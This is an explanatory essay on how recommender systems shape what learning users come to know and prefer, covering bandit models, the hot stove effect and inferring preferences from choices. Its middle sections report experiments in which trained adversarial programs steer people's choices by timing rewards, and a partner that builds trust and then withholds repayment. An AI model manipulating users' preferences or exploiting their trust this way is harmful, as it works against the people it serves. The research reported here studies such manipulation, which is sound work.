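# Users Who Learn from AI Recommendations: How a System's Choices Shape What People Come to Know and Prefer

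## What it means to learn one's own preferences with a system's help

A woman who has heard very little jazz subscribes to a music service. She has to hear more jazz to find out whether she likes it, and the service picks much of what she hears. It fills her playlists and selects the track that follows the one she chose, basing its next picks on what she played through and what she skipped. What she learns about her own taste therefore depends partly on the service's picks, which depend partly on what she has learned so far.

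Recommender systems, such as those run by Netflix, YouTube and Amazon, select items for a person from a large catalogue. Economists, marketing scholars and computer scientists have begun to study how these systems affect a *learning user*, someone who does not yet know how much each option is worth to her and finds out by trying options. Learning users also exist outside entertainment. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who keeps rearranging a desk to see which layout works, while a household robot tries to help.

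### Trying options and counting the loss

The usual mathematical description of the listener's position is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player faces several machines, or *arms*, each of which pays out at random around an average she does not know. In every round she pulls one arm and sees what it paid, but never what the others would have paid. For the listener, the arms are styles of music and the payout, or *reward*, is how much she enjoys the evening. A strategy is a rule that picks her next arm based on her past pulls and rewards.

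A listener gets feedback only on the option she tried, so a bad first impression can last. If the one jazz record she heard was dull, evenings of pop will not correct her impression of jazz. *Exploration* means trying an option to learn about it rather than because it looks best now. The evening may go badly, and any benefit comes on later evenings.

*Regret* is the standard measure of how well a strategy handles this. It has nothing to do with how the listener feels. It is the total reward she lost by not choosing the best option every time:

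Regret(t) = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) × Tₖ(t)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, μₖ is the average reward of arm k, and Tₖ(t) is the number of times she has pulled arm k by round t. Suppose that on a ten-point scale jazz would give her 8 on average, pop 6 and folk 5, and that in thirty evenings she plays pop 24 times, folk 4 times and jazz twice. Her regret is 2 × 24 for the pop plus 3 × 4 for the folk, or 60 points. Neither she nor the service can compute this, because doing so requires knowing the averages she is trying to learn.

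A learner who starts out not knowing the averages cannot avoid regret entirely. Chan and colleagues restate the classical result that, for any strategy, there are some values of the averages for which expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Some strategies achieve this rate, so a good learner's regret keeps growing, but by less and less per round.

Regret can sum the user's losses or the platform's, and for a user who is learning, her own losses are the ones that matter. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what the user lost by following a recommendation, rather than what the platform lost by recommending badly, and reports that only a few studies take the user's perspective.

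### What she can know before pressing play

Records differ from slot machines because a listener can learn something about them in advance. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) restated his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can check before purchase (the style of a dress), and experience qualities, which a buyer cannot (the taste of a brand of canned tuna). He argued that a consumer faced with experience qualities does best to try a fixed number of brands and then stay with the best one, which is effectively a bandit strategy.

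Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, carry the distinction over to recommendation. A film's running time and genre are *search features*, which the viewer knows before watching. A surprise ending is an *experience feature*, which she knows only afterwards. In their model every feature has a weight, which records how much this particular user cares about it, and what she gets out of an item is a sum:

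utility = Σ (weight × search feature) + Σ (weight × experience feature) + random error

Before she consumes an item, she can use only the first sum. She may also be unsure of the weights, even for features she can see. Someone who knows that a film is by Wes Anderson may need to watch several of his films before she knows what she thinks of the style. The model allows her any degree of prior knowledge, including complete knowledge, and she revises her estimates by Bayes' rule after each item.

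A listener may not know what a record contains, or whether she would like it if she did. Rafieian and Zuo, citing earlier work on consumer learning, point out that the same mathematics describes both kinds of ignorance as long as utility is linear in features and weights. In practice, though, what she learns about one record's contents applies only to that record, but if she discovers that long improvisations bore her, she can use that to judge every other record she comes across.

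Lessons that carry over can also mislead. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who receives goods in bundles, feels one overall level of satisfaction with each bundle, and infers each good's value by fitting all her past experiences at once. If every jazz track that the service plays her is both slow and sung, she cannot tell whether she enjoys the tempo or the singing. Hearing more of the same mixture helps very little. Della Lena and colleagues conclude that the amount of experience matters less than its structure, which in their setting a provider designs through playlists, curated feeds and product pairings.

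### How a system can intervene

An *intervention* is any system action that changes which option the user experiences or which information she sees. Interventions differ in how much of the trial they leave to her.

The lightest form of help is to suggest an option. In Rafieian and Zuo's set-up, the user sees one recommended product at the top of a list, with all the others below it. She experiences whichever product she picks, and in principle she can pick any of them. In practice, what she tries depends on her *reliance*, the extent to which she follows the system's recommendation instead of choosing alone. One of the two types of user they study always follows it, so the system determines the whole sequence of products she tries, even though it has removed nothing from the list.

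A system narrows the set of options when it removes some or puts them where a user is unlikely to come across them. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows in the late 1990s. Because the browser was pre-installed and set as the default, users had less exposure to competitors such as Netscape Navigator. Someone who stayed with the default had full experience of Explorer and could learn from it, but she had no experience of Navigator. If her opinion of Navigator was mistaken, nothing in her daily use would have alerted her.

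A system can go further and choose in the user's place. In Chan and colleagues' model, the assistive bandit, the human proposes an arm and the robot decides which arm to play, perhaps a different one. The human then sees which arm the robot played and what reward it produced, so she still experiences the result even though she gives up the final decision. This can benefit her, since the robot may show her a desk layout that is better for her posture and that she would never have tried on her own. But the benefit depends on her experiencing the result herself. If an assistant picked the articles, read them and gave her only its verdict, she would have only second-hand information.

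Choosing what information to show a user is itself an intervention. A predicted rating, a description or the order of the reviews can change what a listener expects of a record she has not heard. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), users' beliefs drive what they consume, and recommendations work by giving them information that changes those beliefs. The listener gets her own evidence about the record only later, if she plays it.

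Nelson's analysis of advertising gives some guidance on how much she can learn from such information. An advertiser has good reason to be truthful about a search quality, because the buyer can usually check it before paying. A claim that a stomach remedy is the most soothing on the market shows only that the brand advertises, because its maker would make the claim even if the remedy were the least soothing. A music service's assurance that she will love an album seems closer to the stomach remedy claim. She cannot check it before listening, so its value to her depends on the service's record and on what the service stands to gain.

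The models differ on whether users also learn from the recommendation itself. Rafieian and Zuo assume that users learn their preferences only through consumption, reasoning that recommender systems are too complex for users to infer anything from the fact that an item was recommended. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, recommendations do give users information. Real listeners probably learn in both ways. If a recommendation is itself evidence, a user can learn something from an item she declines, which Rafieian and Zuo's assumption rules out.

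### Values, beliefs, choices and inferences

"She prefers pop to jazz" can describe what a listener values, what she believes about her options, what she chooses, or what a service infers about her. These can differ, as they do for the listener from the regret calculation. She values jazz more, since it would give her 8 on average and pop would give her 6. But after one dull jazz record she expects jazz to give her 4, so tonight she plays pop. The service logs the play and lowers its estimate of her interest in jazz. The sentence is true of her belief and her choice but false of her values, and the service has drawn a false conclusion about those values from an accurate record.

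Any of the four can change while another stays the same. Della Lena and colleagues assume that the consumer's true preferences are fixed and that only her estimates of them change. Her evaluations can still shift over time and contradict one another locally, which looks like fickle taste to an observer. If our listener hears three good jazz records and starts playing jazz every night, she has changed her mind about an option without changing what she values. A preference shift, in which what she values does change, is also possible and raises separate questions.

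A listener's choices can differ from her beliefs about what she will enjoy, too. She may put on jazz while expecting to enjoy it less than pop, because she wants to find out whether she likes it. She may accept whatever the system plays next, or give in to something she knows she will not be glad she chose. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites work by Anwar and Hardt that separates what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests, and shows that a recommender can exploit the difference.

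Asking the user what she prefers does not avoid these problems. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed* and those that people report when asked *stated*. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists familiar drawbacks of both, including that people are not fully rational, may report their preferences inaccurately, and respond to the wording of a question. Stated preferences have another drawback when a user is still learning what she likes. She can answer a well-worded question honestly and still be wrong, because she can report only what she believes she prefers.

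The system is in a worse position than she is because it usually sees only her choice. According to the same paper, if the system also keeps adjusting to the data, a better fit between its predictions and people's behaviour has three possible explanations that are hard to tell apart: the system may know its users better, the users may have changed, or they may have picked up habits from it that suit its objective. The system learns even less when users rely on it. In the model of *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), a moderately competent recommender learns very slowly because users follow it blindly, and choices that repeat its recommendations give it little information. If the recommender tells users when it is undecided, their choices show whether its estimate was too high or too low, and the error shrinks quickly. This depends on users knowing something the recommender does not. When a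 user who is still learning departs from a recommendation, her choice reveals only what she currently believes, which may be wrong.

### Why researchers model the influence in both directions

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that designers of AI systems rarely consider how systems and users shape one another. The journal version, published under the same title in 2025, softens "rarely" to "only sometimes" and is presented as a survey rather than a position paper, as the preprint was. Many common recommenders treat a viewer's preferences as fixed quantities to be estimated. Others learn by trial and error on simulated viewers, who are usually simpler than real ones, and a program that optimises hard for its reward can end up manipulating the preferences it was meant to serve.

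Dean and colleagues propose the *formal interaction model*, in which user and system each have an internal state, a rule for how inputs change that state, and a rule for producing outputs. The system's recommendations are the user's input, and her clicks and viewing times are the system's input. To qualify, a model must let the recommendations change the user's state. If only the system's estimate of her changes, the model still has a feedback loop but falls outside the definition. A user who learns but whose values stay fixed can fit the definition, because her beliefs can serve as the state.

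Their small example concerns boredom. At each step, a viewer's attention span halves and then increases by the quality of the latest video. Her watch time is the quality multiplied by the span. Without random disturbances, and with quality held at 1, the span and the watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5 and stays there, the span drifts down to 1 and the watch time to 0.5, so halving the quality eventually cuts the watch time to a quarter. A program that treats her interests as fixed and infers them from her watch time would conclude that she cares far less for this sort of video than she once did, when in fact its own weaker picks have shortened her attention span.

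Dean and colleagues see four uses for such models. Researchers can build them into simulators in which users react to the system. They can estimate the models' parameters from real data to monitor how strong the influence is, or discover that the model was wrong. They can predict how a change of algorithm would affect people. They can also design measures to control the effect, whether in the algorithm, the interface or public policy. Most of the work on content recommendation that the survey covers tries to anticipate or control effects. Much less of it specifies interactions in enough detail for a realistic simulator, or monitors them in practice.

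The viewer models in the survey mostly include preferences or opinions in the user's state, where they drift towards the recommended content, away from it, or into boredom. In that literature, "bandit" often describes options whose rewards change as the viewer consumes them, but in Chan and colleagues' problem the average rewards stay fixed and the user has yet to discover them.

Dean and colleagues also ask how well researchers can measure the quantities in a model. Clicks and watch time are easy to observe, but psychological states may be impossible to observe. Researchers can infer these states from behaviour only if the model is identifiable, meaning that different hidden quantities would produce different data. Values and beliefs are both hidden. A listener who avoids jazz because she dislikes it can have the same listening history as one who avoids it because she has misjudged it.

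## How selective experience changes later choices

A listener who has misjudged jazz could correct the mistake by listening to more of it, but her low opinion of jazz keeps her from doing so. Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one (retold in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*).

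Selective experience changes later choices because people are more likely to correct an overestimate than an underestimate. Someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it, and the disappointing results lower her estimate, but if she underrates it, she stops choosing it and gets no new results that could raise her estimate. This can happen even if she is neither timid nor careless with evidence. Denrell and March argued that people and organisations can look averse to risk or resistant to change simply because they repeat what has worked. The effect is strongest for risky options. When two options have the same average result, the more variable one is more likely to produce a very bad result early on, and she may never try it again.

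### A better option that most users abandon

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A user chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A always pays 0.5, and she knows this. Option B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so it pays 0.6 on average, but she does not know these odds. She starts with a uniform prior on B's success rate, meaning she considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. In each round she picks the option with the higher estimated payoff, and she chooses B if the two tie.

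With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives a simple estimate after some wins and losses on B:

estimate of B = (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

Before any trial, her estimate for B is 1/2, which ties with A, so she tries B. From then on, the estimate is at least 1/2 exactly when she has had at least as many wins as losses. She switches to A the first time her losses outnumber her wins, and she never returns to B, because she learns nothing about B while playing A.

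To find the probability that she leaves, let q be the chance that her score (wins minus losses) ever drops one point below where it stands now. With probability 0.4 the next trial is a loss and the drop has happened. With probability 0.6 it is a win, and her score then has to drop by two points, which has probability q². So

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Since B wins more often than it loses, she has some chance of never falling behind, which rules out 1. She therefore abandons the better option with probability 2/3, or 0.4/0.6.

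Much of this happens on the first trial, when four in ten users lose, lower their estimate of B to 1/3 and stop choosing it. That estimate is correct for their prior after one loss, but they fail to explore. By their own estimate, one more trial of B would lower their expected score by only 1/6 of a point, and if B turned out to be good, they could benefit in every later round. Because they don't try it again, each user's regret keeps growing by 0.1 every round.

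The opposite mistake corrects itself. If B paid off with probability 0.4, making it worse than A, the same user would always leave it eventually, after five trials on average.

Now suppose a system gives her ten trials of B before letting her choose. If she wins four or fewer, she leaves at once. If she wins five or more, she leaves only if her score drops to −1, and each point of the drop has probability 2/3. For example, with six wins and four losses, her score is 2 and has to drop three points, so she leaves with probability (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

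| Wins in ten trials | Probability | Chance that she ever leaves B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0.166 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| 7 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| 8 | 0.121 | 0.059 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.046 | 0.024 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives about 0.41, so about two in five users still leave the better option with the ten trials. Without the trials, roughly another quarter of all users would have left it.

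If the system is wrong about B, this protection also keeps her on B for longer. With a success rate of 0.4, the ten compulsory trials would keep her on B for about fourteen trials on average instead of five. Denrell and March describe a general form of this trade-off, in which slower or less precise adaptation makes people more willing to try risky and new things but also more likely to persist with options that are poor in the long run.

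If a system withholds B from the start, a user can choose only A, and her estimate of B stays at 1/2. If the system makes B available after fifty rounds, she has lost five points and still has the same 2/3 chance of giving up on B once she tries it. Withholding B later does less harm to her knowledge. A user who is already well ahead on B remembers that and returns to it when she can. If the system withdraws B just after she has given up on it, perhaps because she no longer picks it, her choices don't change. But she can no longer return to B by accident or out of curiosity. In each of these cases the log fills up with plays of A, and what an observer should infer from them is a separate question.

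### Fewer trials are enough

When a user responds poorly to something, recommenders usually show less of it rather than none. The hot stove effect still occurs in this case. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that a learner who averages everything she has seen will, on average, underestimate an option whenever a worse first impression leads her to take a smaller second sample.

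In his illustration, the option's true average is 0. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero and only one more if they averaged below. The further samples average 0 in expectation. If the first two averaged +1, her final average is expected to be 1/6, and if they averaged −1, it is expected to be −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later samples dilute the bad ones less, which biases her final average downward. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, that average is −0.141 in expectation and falls below zero 58.7% of the time. The bias is larger when payoffs are more variable, and it disappears as samples accumulate.

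Selective experience also skews the beliefs of Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples, though less. When Denrell simulated Bayesian learners facing options of which exactly half had a true value below zero, 53.4% of them ended up with a negative estimate, and 57.7% did when the payoffs were noisier. Beliefs were still correct on average across all learners, because the pessimists had seen less and held milder beliefs than the optimists.

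The proof holds no matter who decides the size of the second sample, so a service that cuts back on jazz after one skipped track produces the same bias as a listener who cuts back herself. Denrell also proves that taking more samples after a bad start leads to overestimates. This implies that a service that kept recommending jazz to people who disliked their first record would lead them to somewhat overrate the genre.

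In the simulations of *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, the trap is worst for learners who give a lot of weight to their latest experience, or who nearly always choose whatever currently looks best. The A/B user is an extreme case of the second kind.

Missing feedback doesn't explain everything that looks like a hot stove effect, though. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* describes an experiment in which one option gradually became better or worse. People who saw only the result of their own choice picked the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% after a decline. When people also saw what they would have got from the other option, the figures were 52% and 64%. The gap roughly halved, but people were still slower to notice improvement than decline. A system that showed users what they were missing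 would probably not eliminate the difference.

### Steering people by placing rewards

In the cases so far, the system decides only which trials a user gets. A system that also controls their outcomes can deliberately create a false impression, and researchers have measured how much this can influence people.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced the Choice Engineering Competition, in which contestants try to make people choose one of two options, the target, as often as possible. Each person makes 100 choices and earns a small reward whenever the option she picks carries one on that trial. She never learns whether the other option carried a reward. Contestants decide which trials carry rewards for each option, and they must place exactly 25 on each. They can fix the whole schedule in advance (the static track) or write a program that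 responds to each person's choices (the dynamic track).

The contest requires both options to carry the same number of rewards, so a person can come to prefer one of them only because of which rewards she finds. Without this constraint, anyone could win by rewarding only the target.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, took up the same task with machine learning. They first needed a stand-in for people, because training a steering program takes far more trials than they could run on volunteers. They used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past trials. After each trial, it updates the summary with the last choice and whether that choice was rewarded, then outputs the probability of each next choice. They fitted this *learner model* to the choices of 484 earlier participants, who had played without an adversary.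 They settled on a small network of ten units after testing which size best predicted held-out choices.

They then trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against the learner model. On each trial, the adversary set whether each option would be rewarded if chosen, and it scored a point whenever the model chose the target. Its inputs were the model's internal summary, the trial number and the number of rewards it had already assigned. In the live experiment, the learner model was given each participant's real choices instead of making its own, so the adversary always had an up-to-date summary of what that person had experienced.

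The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from two options with equal rewards. In simulation with the adversary, the learner model had chosen the target 76.4% of the time.

In simulated games, the adversary placed rewards on the target when the learner was likely to choose it, and on the other option when she was unlikely to choose that one. It typically began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the learner had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other option's rewards while she wasn't choosing it, and rewarded the target less often to save some rewards for later. If she switched to the other option, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring her back. Some simulated learners tended to return to the target immediately after trying the other option and getting no reward. With them, the adversary placed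 a reward on the other option just after they had left it.

This experiment was designed to give people the hot stove problem. Half of the rewards were on the other option, but people who tried it mostly found nothing, so they concluded that it was poor and tried it less. The adversary then had more trials on which it could place rewards there that people would miss.

Success depended on having a good model of the person. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner keeps an estimate for each option and updates it after every result. That adversary achieved 73.4% against Q-learning but only 58.1% against the model of human players, and the adversary built for humans achieved only 55.2% against Q-learning. Dan and Loewenstein had found much the same in simulations, where a responsive schedule steered a Q-learner to the target 70% of the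 time if they had designed it for a Q-learner and 52% if for a different model.

The same method can also be used to make outcomes more equal. In another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, participants invested money over ten rounds with a computer partner that set how much to return. The researchers trained one partner to maximise its own earnings. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then repaid less and less, and returned nothing in the last round. They trained another to equalise the two sides' earnings, and it produced a smaller earnings gap than a partner that repaid at random. Both trained partners influenced people by the same means, but the researchers had given them different objectives.

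### The pattern that won the competition

The organisers of the Choice Engineering Competition recruited 3,521 people and paired each with one submitted algorithm. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the algorithm that produced the largest bias. The algorithm, called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), was based on the idea that people are drawn to regularity, and it contained no mathematical model of the learner.

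RaCaS rewarded the target in a pattern that people could follow. At first every second click on the target earned a reward, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before the intervals shortened again. A participant who tried the other option got nothing from it for most of the session, and the pattern on the target stopped until she had committed to the target again. The algorithm placed the other option's rewards on trials when the target was also about to give one and she was unlikely to choose the other option, and it left the rest for the final trials.

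The 262 people who faced the two nearly identical versions of RaCaS chose the target over the alternative 69.8% of the time. Both versions outperformed every rival schedule. In Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' direct comparison with one of those rivals, the lead was somewhere between 2 and 8 percentage points.

The participants were trying to earn as many rewards as they could, and RaCaS did not help them. They collected about 25 each, no more than they would have by clicking at random. Those who had divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. People who favored one option therefore lost rewards by doing so, but their preference seemed justified to them because the neglected option had given them fewer rewards per try.

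It is less clear whether the lesson is about patterns. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for regularity from a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty. A simpler learner might also have stayed for the rewards alone, regardless of their pattern. The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, draw a different lesson in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). They conclude that designs based on quantitative models were the most successful at shaping behaviour, which seems to conflict with a win for RaCaS, an algorithm built on intuition. The tracks may explain the difference. RaCaS competed in the dynamic track, while an earlier preprint on the results covered only the static track, where schedules were fixed in advance. If the organisers' 2025 conclusion also concerns the static track, both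 claims can be true.

*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines how such steering changes the way people choose. George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small, four-unit recurrent networks to people's choices and looked for *fixed points*. A fixed point is the value at which the network's leaning towards one option or the other settles when it receives the same event over and over, such as an unrewarded choice of the first option. For that event, the fixed point moved from a slight leaning one way in ordinary play (−0.24) to a strong leaning the other way under an adversary (+1.11).

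The conference lists two versions of the paper, which report the same shifts but interpret them differently. In one, the adversary changes only specific parts of a person's choice dynamics. In the bandit task, the fixed points after unrewarded choices move, while those after rewarded choices do not change significantly. In the other version, George and colleagues write that adversaries reshape the entire landscape. For the bandit task, the reported numbers fit the narrower reading better, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that nothing moved. The narrower reading would also make sense given the adversary's tactics, which depend on people returning to the target after an unrewarded choice. The wider reading leads to a proposed audit, in which an inspector would fit such a network to each user's log and flag unusual drift in the fixed point after unrewarded choices. On a music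 service, the inspector would first have to know which plays went unrewarded, which usually only the listener knows.

### From a laboratory adversary to a recommender

These experiments show that people can form a lasting preference between two equally good options because of when rewards appear. They don't show that a recommender could do the same. The adversary worked mainly by deciding whether the next click would be rewarded, which a recommender mostly can't do. A music service can put a dull record at the top of the list, but it can't make a listener enjoy it.

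*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a recommender's situation, because the experiment influenced only what participants were exposed to. Participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. For the first sixteen draws the computer chose the bag, supposedly at random, but it actually chose one bag twelve times and the other four times. Participants then learned which colour mattered for their pay and made 84 draws of their own.

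The uneven start tended to make people link the bag they had seen most with the colour they had seen most, though the bags did not differ. This false belief helped that bag only when the common colour was the good one. When the rare colour was good, people initially favoured the bag they had seen less. Showing someone more of an option can therefore make her favour it less if most of what she sees is disappointing.

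The effect was modest and mostly faded. In the first experiment, where participants could only win points, they chose the apparently better bag between 57% and 59% of the time overall, but the preference had largely worn off after about a third of the free draws, and their final beliefs showed no significant bias. In the second, where participants could only lose points, only those who rarely lost still held a biased belief at the end. Vanlooy and colleagues contrast this with a 2020 experiment by Harris and colleagues that mixed gains and losses, in which frequent rewards sustained the bias for the whole task. Exposure can have a lasting effect, but this seems to require certain conditions, one of which may be that people are doing well enough to see little reason to try alternatives.

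One of the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues also did not manipulate rewards. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols, and this raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. Order alone therefore affected behavior, but the errors were lapses of attention, so they provide little evidence about what people come to prefer.

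Controlling exposure can also give a service some control over rewards, however. A listener forms opinions about jazz as well as about single records, and the service chooses which jazz records she hears. If it can predict which ones she will enjoy, as it is built to do, it can make jazz as a whole seem better or worse by starting her with records she will like or dislike. This makes its position closer to the adversary's when she is choosing between styles. The service is still limited by the records that exist and by how well it predicts, and none of these experiments measures how much it could influence her opinions within those limits.

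The stakes were also tiny. Participants in the competition and in the bandit experiment of Dezfouli and colleagues received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward. With so little to gain, people may settle on a tolerable option sooner than they would when choosing a career or a doctor. Choosing the next song may be similar to the experiment in this respect. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that laboratory results may not carry over to real settings, but they suggest that their 69.8% is a lower bound on what such an algorithm could achieve, because they made several design choices arbitrarily. A better-tuned algorithm could plausibly do better in the same task, but the result doesn't establish a lower bound for a different task in which the system has less control.

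Longer use could strengthen or weaken these effects. A hundred clicks take a few minutes, but a subscriber may use a service for years, which gives her far more chances to find what she has been missing and gives the service far more data on how she responds. She can also learn about the options elsewhere. A friend might play her a good jazz record and undo a bad first impression that the service's recommendations would not have corrected. Field evidence is needed to determine how often this happens on real platforms, because participants in these experiments learned about the options only from the screen.

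## Inferring what a user wants while the user is still finding out

Suppose a user in the A/B example tries B once and then picks A nine times in a row. The service has a record of those ten choices but not of the rewards. The right conclusion about B depends on the service's assumption about how she chooses.

Most methods for inferring preferences assume a *noisily optimal user*, who already knows which option is best and fails to choose it only through random error. Chan and colleagues use a simple version, in which she usually picks the best option but, with some small probability, picks at random. In another common version, *Boltzmann rationality*, she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability that she picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

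Inference is easy if a user's preference is fixed. Each choice is then independent evidence of that preference, so the service can count choices and trust the count more as it grows. When the user is still learning, the choices depend on each other. A listener who hears one dull jazz record and wrongly concludes that they dislike jazz may then choose pop for a hundred evenings because of that record.

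A more flexible model of error does not solve this. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, study what happens when a recommender assumes the wrong distribution of random errors. In their example, two standard models both give a user an 11.9% chance of picking the weaker of two items. When a third item is added, that chance falls to 9.0% under one model and 5.3% under the other, so the two would infer different preferences from the same choices. Their method estimates the error distribution from the choices themselves, and on synthetic data it worked well whichever distribution had produced them. But it still requires the errors to be independent of one another, and a learning user's errors depend on what she happened to experience earlier.

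### Recovering rewards from choices alone

Chan and colleagues call the task of recovering the arms' rewards from a learner's choices alone the *inverse bandit problem*. The observer knows, or assumes, the strategy by which the learner turns past rewards into choices. Since he can't see the rewards, he has to consider every sequence of rewards she might have received. Writing θ for the unknown quantities that determine the rewards, Bayes' rule gives

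P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × Σ Πₜ [ P(choiceₜ | earlier choices and rewards) × P(rewardₜ | choiceₜ, θ) ]

The sum runs over all possible reward sequences, and the product runs over the rounds. A sequence contributes a lot to the sum if θ makes its rewards likely and a learner who received them would probably have made the recorded choices.

In the A/B example, θ is B's success rate, and the observer starts out with a uniform prior on it. A's payments are fixed, so only two sequences are possible. If B paid off on its one trial, a greedy learner would have raised her estimate to 2/3 and chosen B again, so nine picks of A have probability 0. If B failed, she would have switched to A for good, so they have probability 1. The sum is therefore

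θ × 0 + (1 − θ) × 1 = 1 − θ

The observer's new density for θ, scaled to integrate to 1, is 2(1 − θ). The area under it between 0.5 and 1 is 0.25. He infers that B failed once and has a 25% chance of being the better option.

An observer who assumes a noisily optimal user does a different calculation. Suppose she picks at random 10% of the time. Half of those random picks land on the better option anyway, so she picks the better option 95% of the time and the worse one 5% of the time. If B is better, the record has probability 0.95 × 0.05⁹. If A is better, it has probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹. With even prior odds, the odds that B is better are

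(0.95 × 0.05⁹) / (0.05 × 0.95⁹) = (0.05 / 0.95)⁸ = 1 / 19⁸

or about 1 in 17 billion.

Both observers lean towards A, which is reasonable after one failure, but the second is too certain. In the example B is better, and four in ten users leave exactly this record. Each further pick of A divides the second observer's odds on B by another 19. The first observer learns nothing from those picks, because a greedy learner who has left B would pick A whatever B was worth. Even if the second observer assumed that she picked at random half the time, his odds on B would be 1 in 6,561.

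Unlike a count, the model of a greedy learner also uses information about when she left B. The longer she stayed, the closer B must have come to matching A. If she left after three trials, she must have had one win and two losses, and the chance that B is better is 31%. If she left after twenty-one trials, the chance is 42%.

### Five choices, five ways of learning

Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure how much worse an observer's inferences get when he ignores that a person is learning. The simulated person chose among four arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0, and the observer began with a uniform prior on each arm's success rate. After watching five choices, he computed two posteriors, one using the correct model of how the person learned and one assuming she was noisily optimal. Chan and colleagues scored each posterior by the logarithm of the density it gave to the true success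 rates.

| How the person actually chose | Score with the correct learning model | Score assuming noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy: the best average so far, with a random pick 10% of the time | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift: repeat after a win, switch after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling: pick each arm with the probability that it is best | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit: favour arms that look good or are uncertain, with some randomness | 0.03 | −0.30 |
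| Gittins index: a near-optimal balance of exploring and earning | 0.94 | 0.20 |

A uniform prior has density 1 everywhere, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A score of 0 therefore means that the observer gives the true rates the same density as before he saw any choices. A negative score means that he has moved belief away from the true rates and would have done better to ignore the choices. For the ε-greedy learner, if the logarithms are natural, the density at the true rates rose from 1 to about 1.6 under the correct model and fell to about 0.8 under the noisily optimal model.

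For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed noisy optimality did worse than one who relied on the prior alone. For two of those three, though, the observer learned almost nothing from five choices even with the correct model. Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit both involve a good deal of chance, which makes it hard to infer the rewards from the choices. Win-stay-lose-shift is a crude way to learn, but its choices are very easy to interpret because the learner stays after a win and switches after a loss. When the person already knew what she wanted and chose with noisy optimality, and the observer assumed so, the score was 1.55, better than for any of the learners.

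### How much a learner's choices can reveal

More choices help, but mostly with the options that she keeps trying. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove a limit on any method of estimating an option's average reward from a learner's choices. If she is expected to try an option n times, there are always cases in which the expected error is at least

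(1/16) × min(1, 1/√n)

for rewards between 0 and 1. Halving this floor takes four times as many trials. Since a good learner's trials of poor options grow only logarithmically, going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers the floor by only about 30%. What is good for her regret is bad for the observer.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless see learning as an opportunity. Someone who already knows the best option and always picks it reveals only that the others are worse. A learner who gives up the others one by one also reveals how much worse they are, as the A/B user does by when she exits. Guo and colleagues built estimators that match the limit for two well-known families of bandit strategy, but the observer has to know which strategy the learner uses. For some strategies, no observer can infer how much worse the other options are. For example, if the learner tries options at random for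 a fixed period and then commits to the one with the best average, the observer learns which option won but not by how much.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer about a learner's preferences if he knows only that she does well in the end. They consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero, and show that in general the observer can identify only her best option. In their proof, a learner always picks the first option. Her regret is zero whether only that option gives a reward or all the options give the same reward. Because she makes the same choices in both cases, the observer cannot learn how she values the other options, however long he watches.

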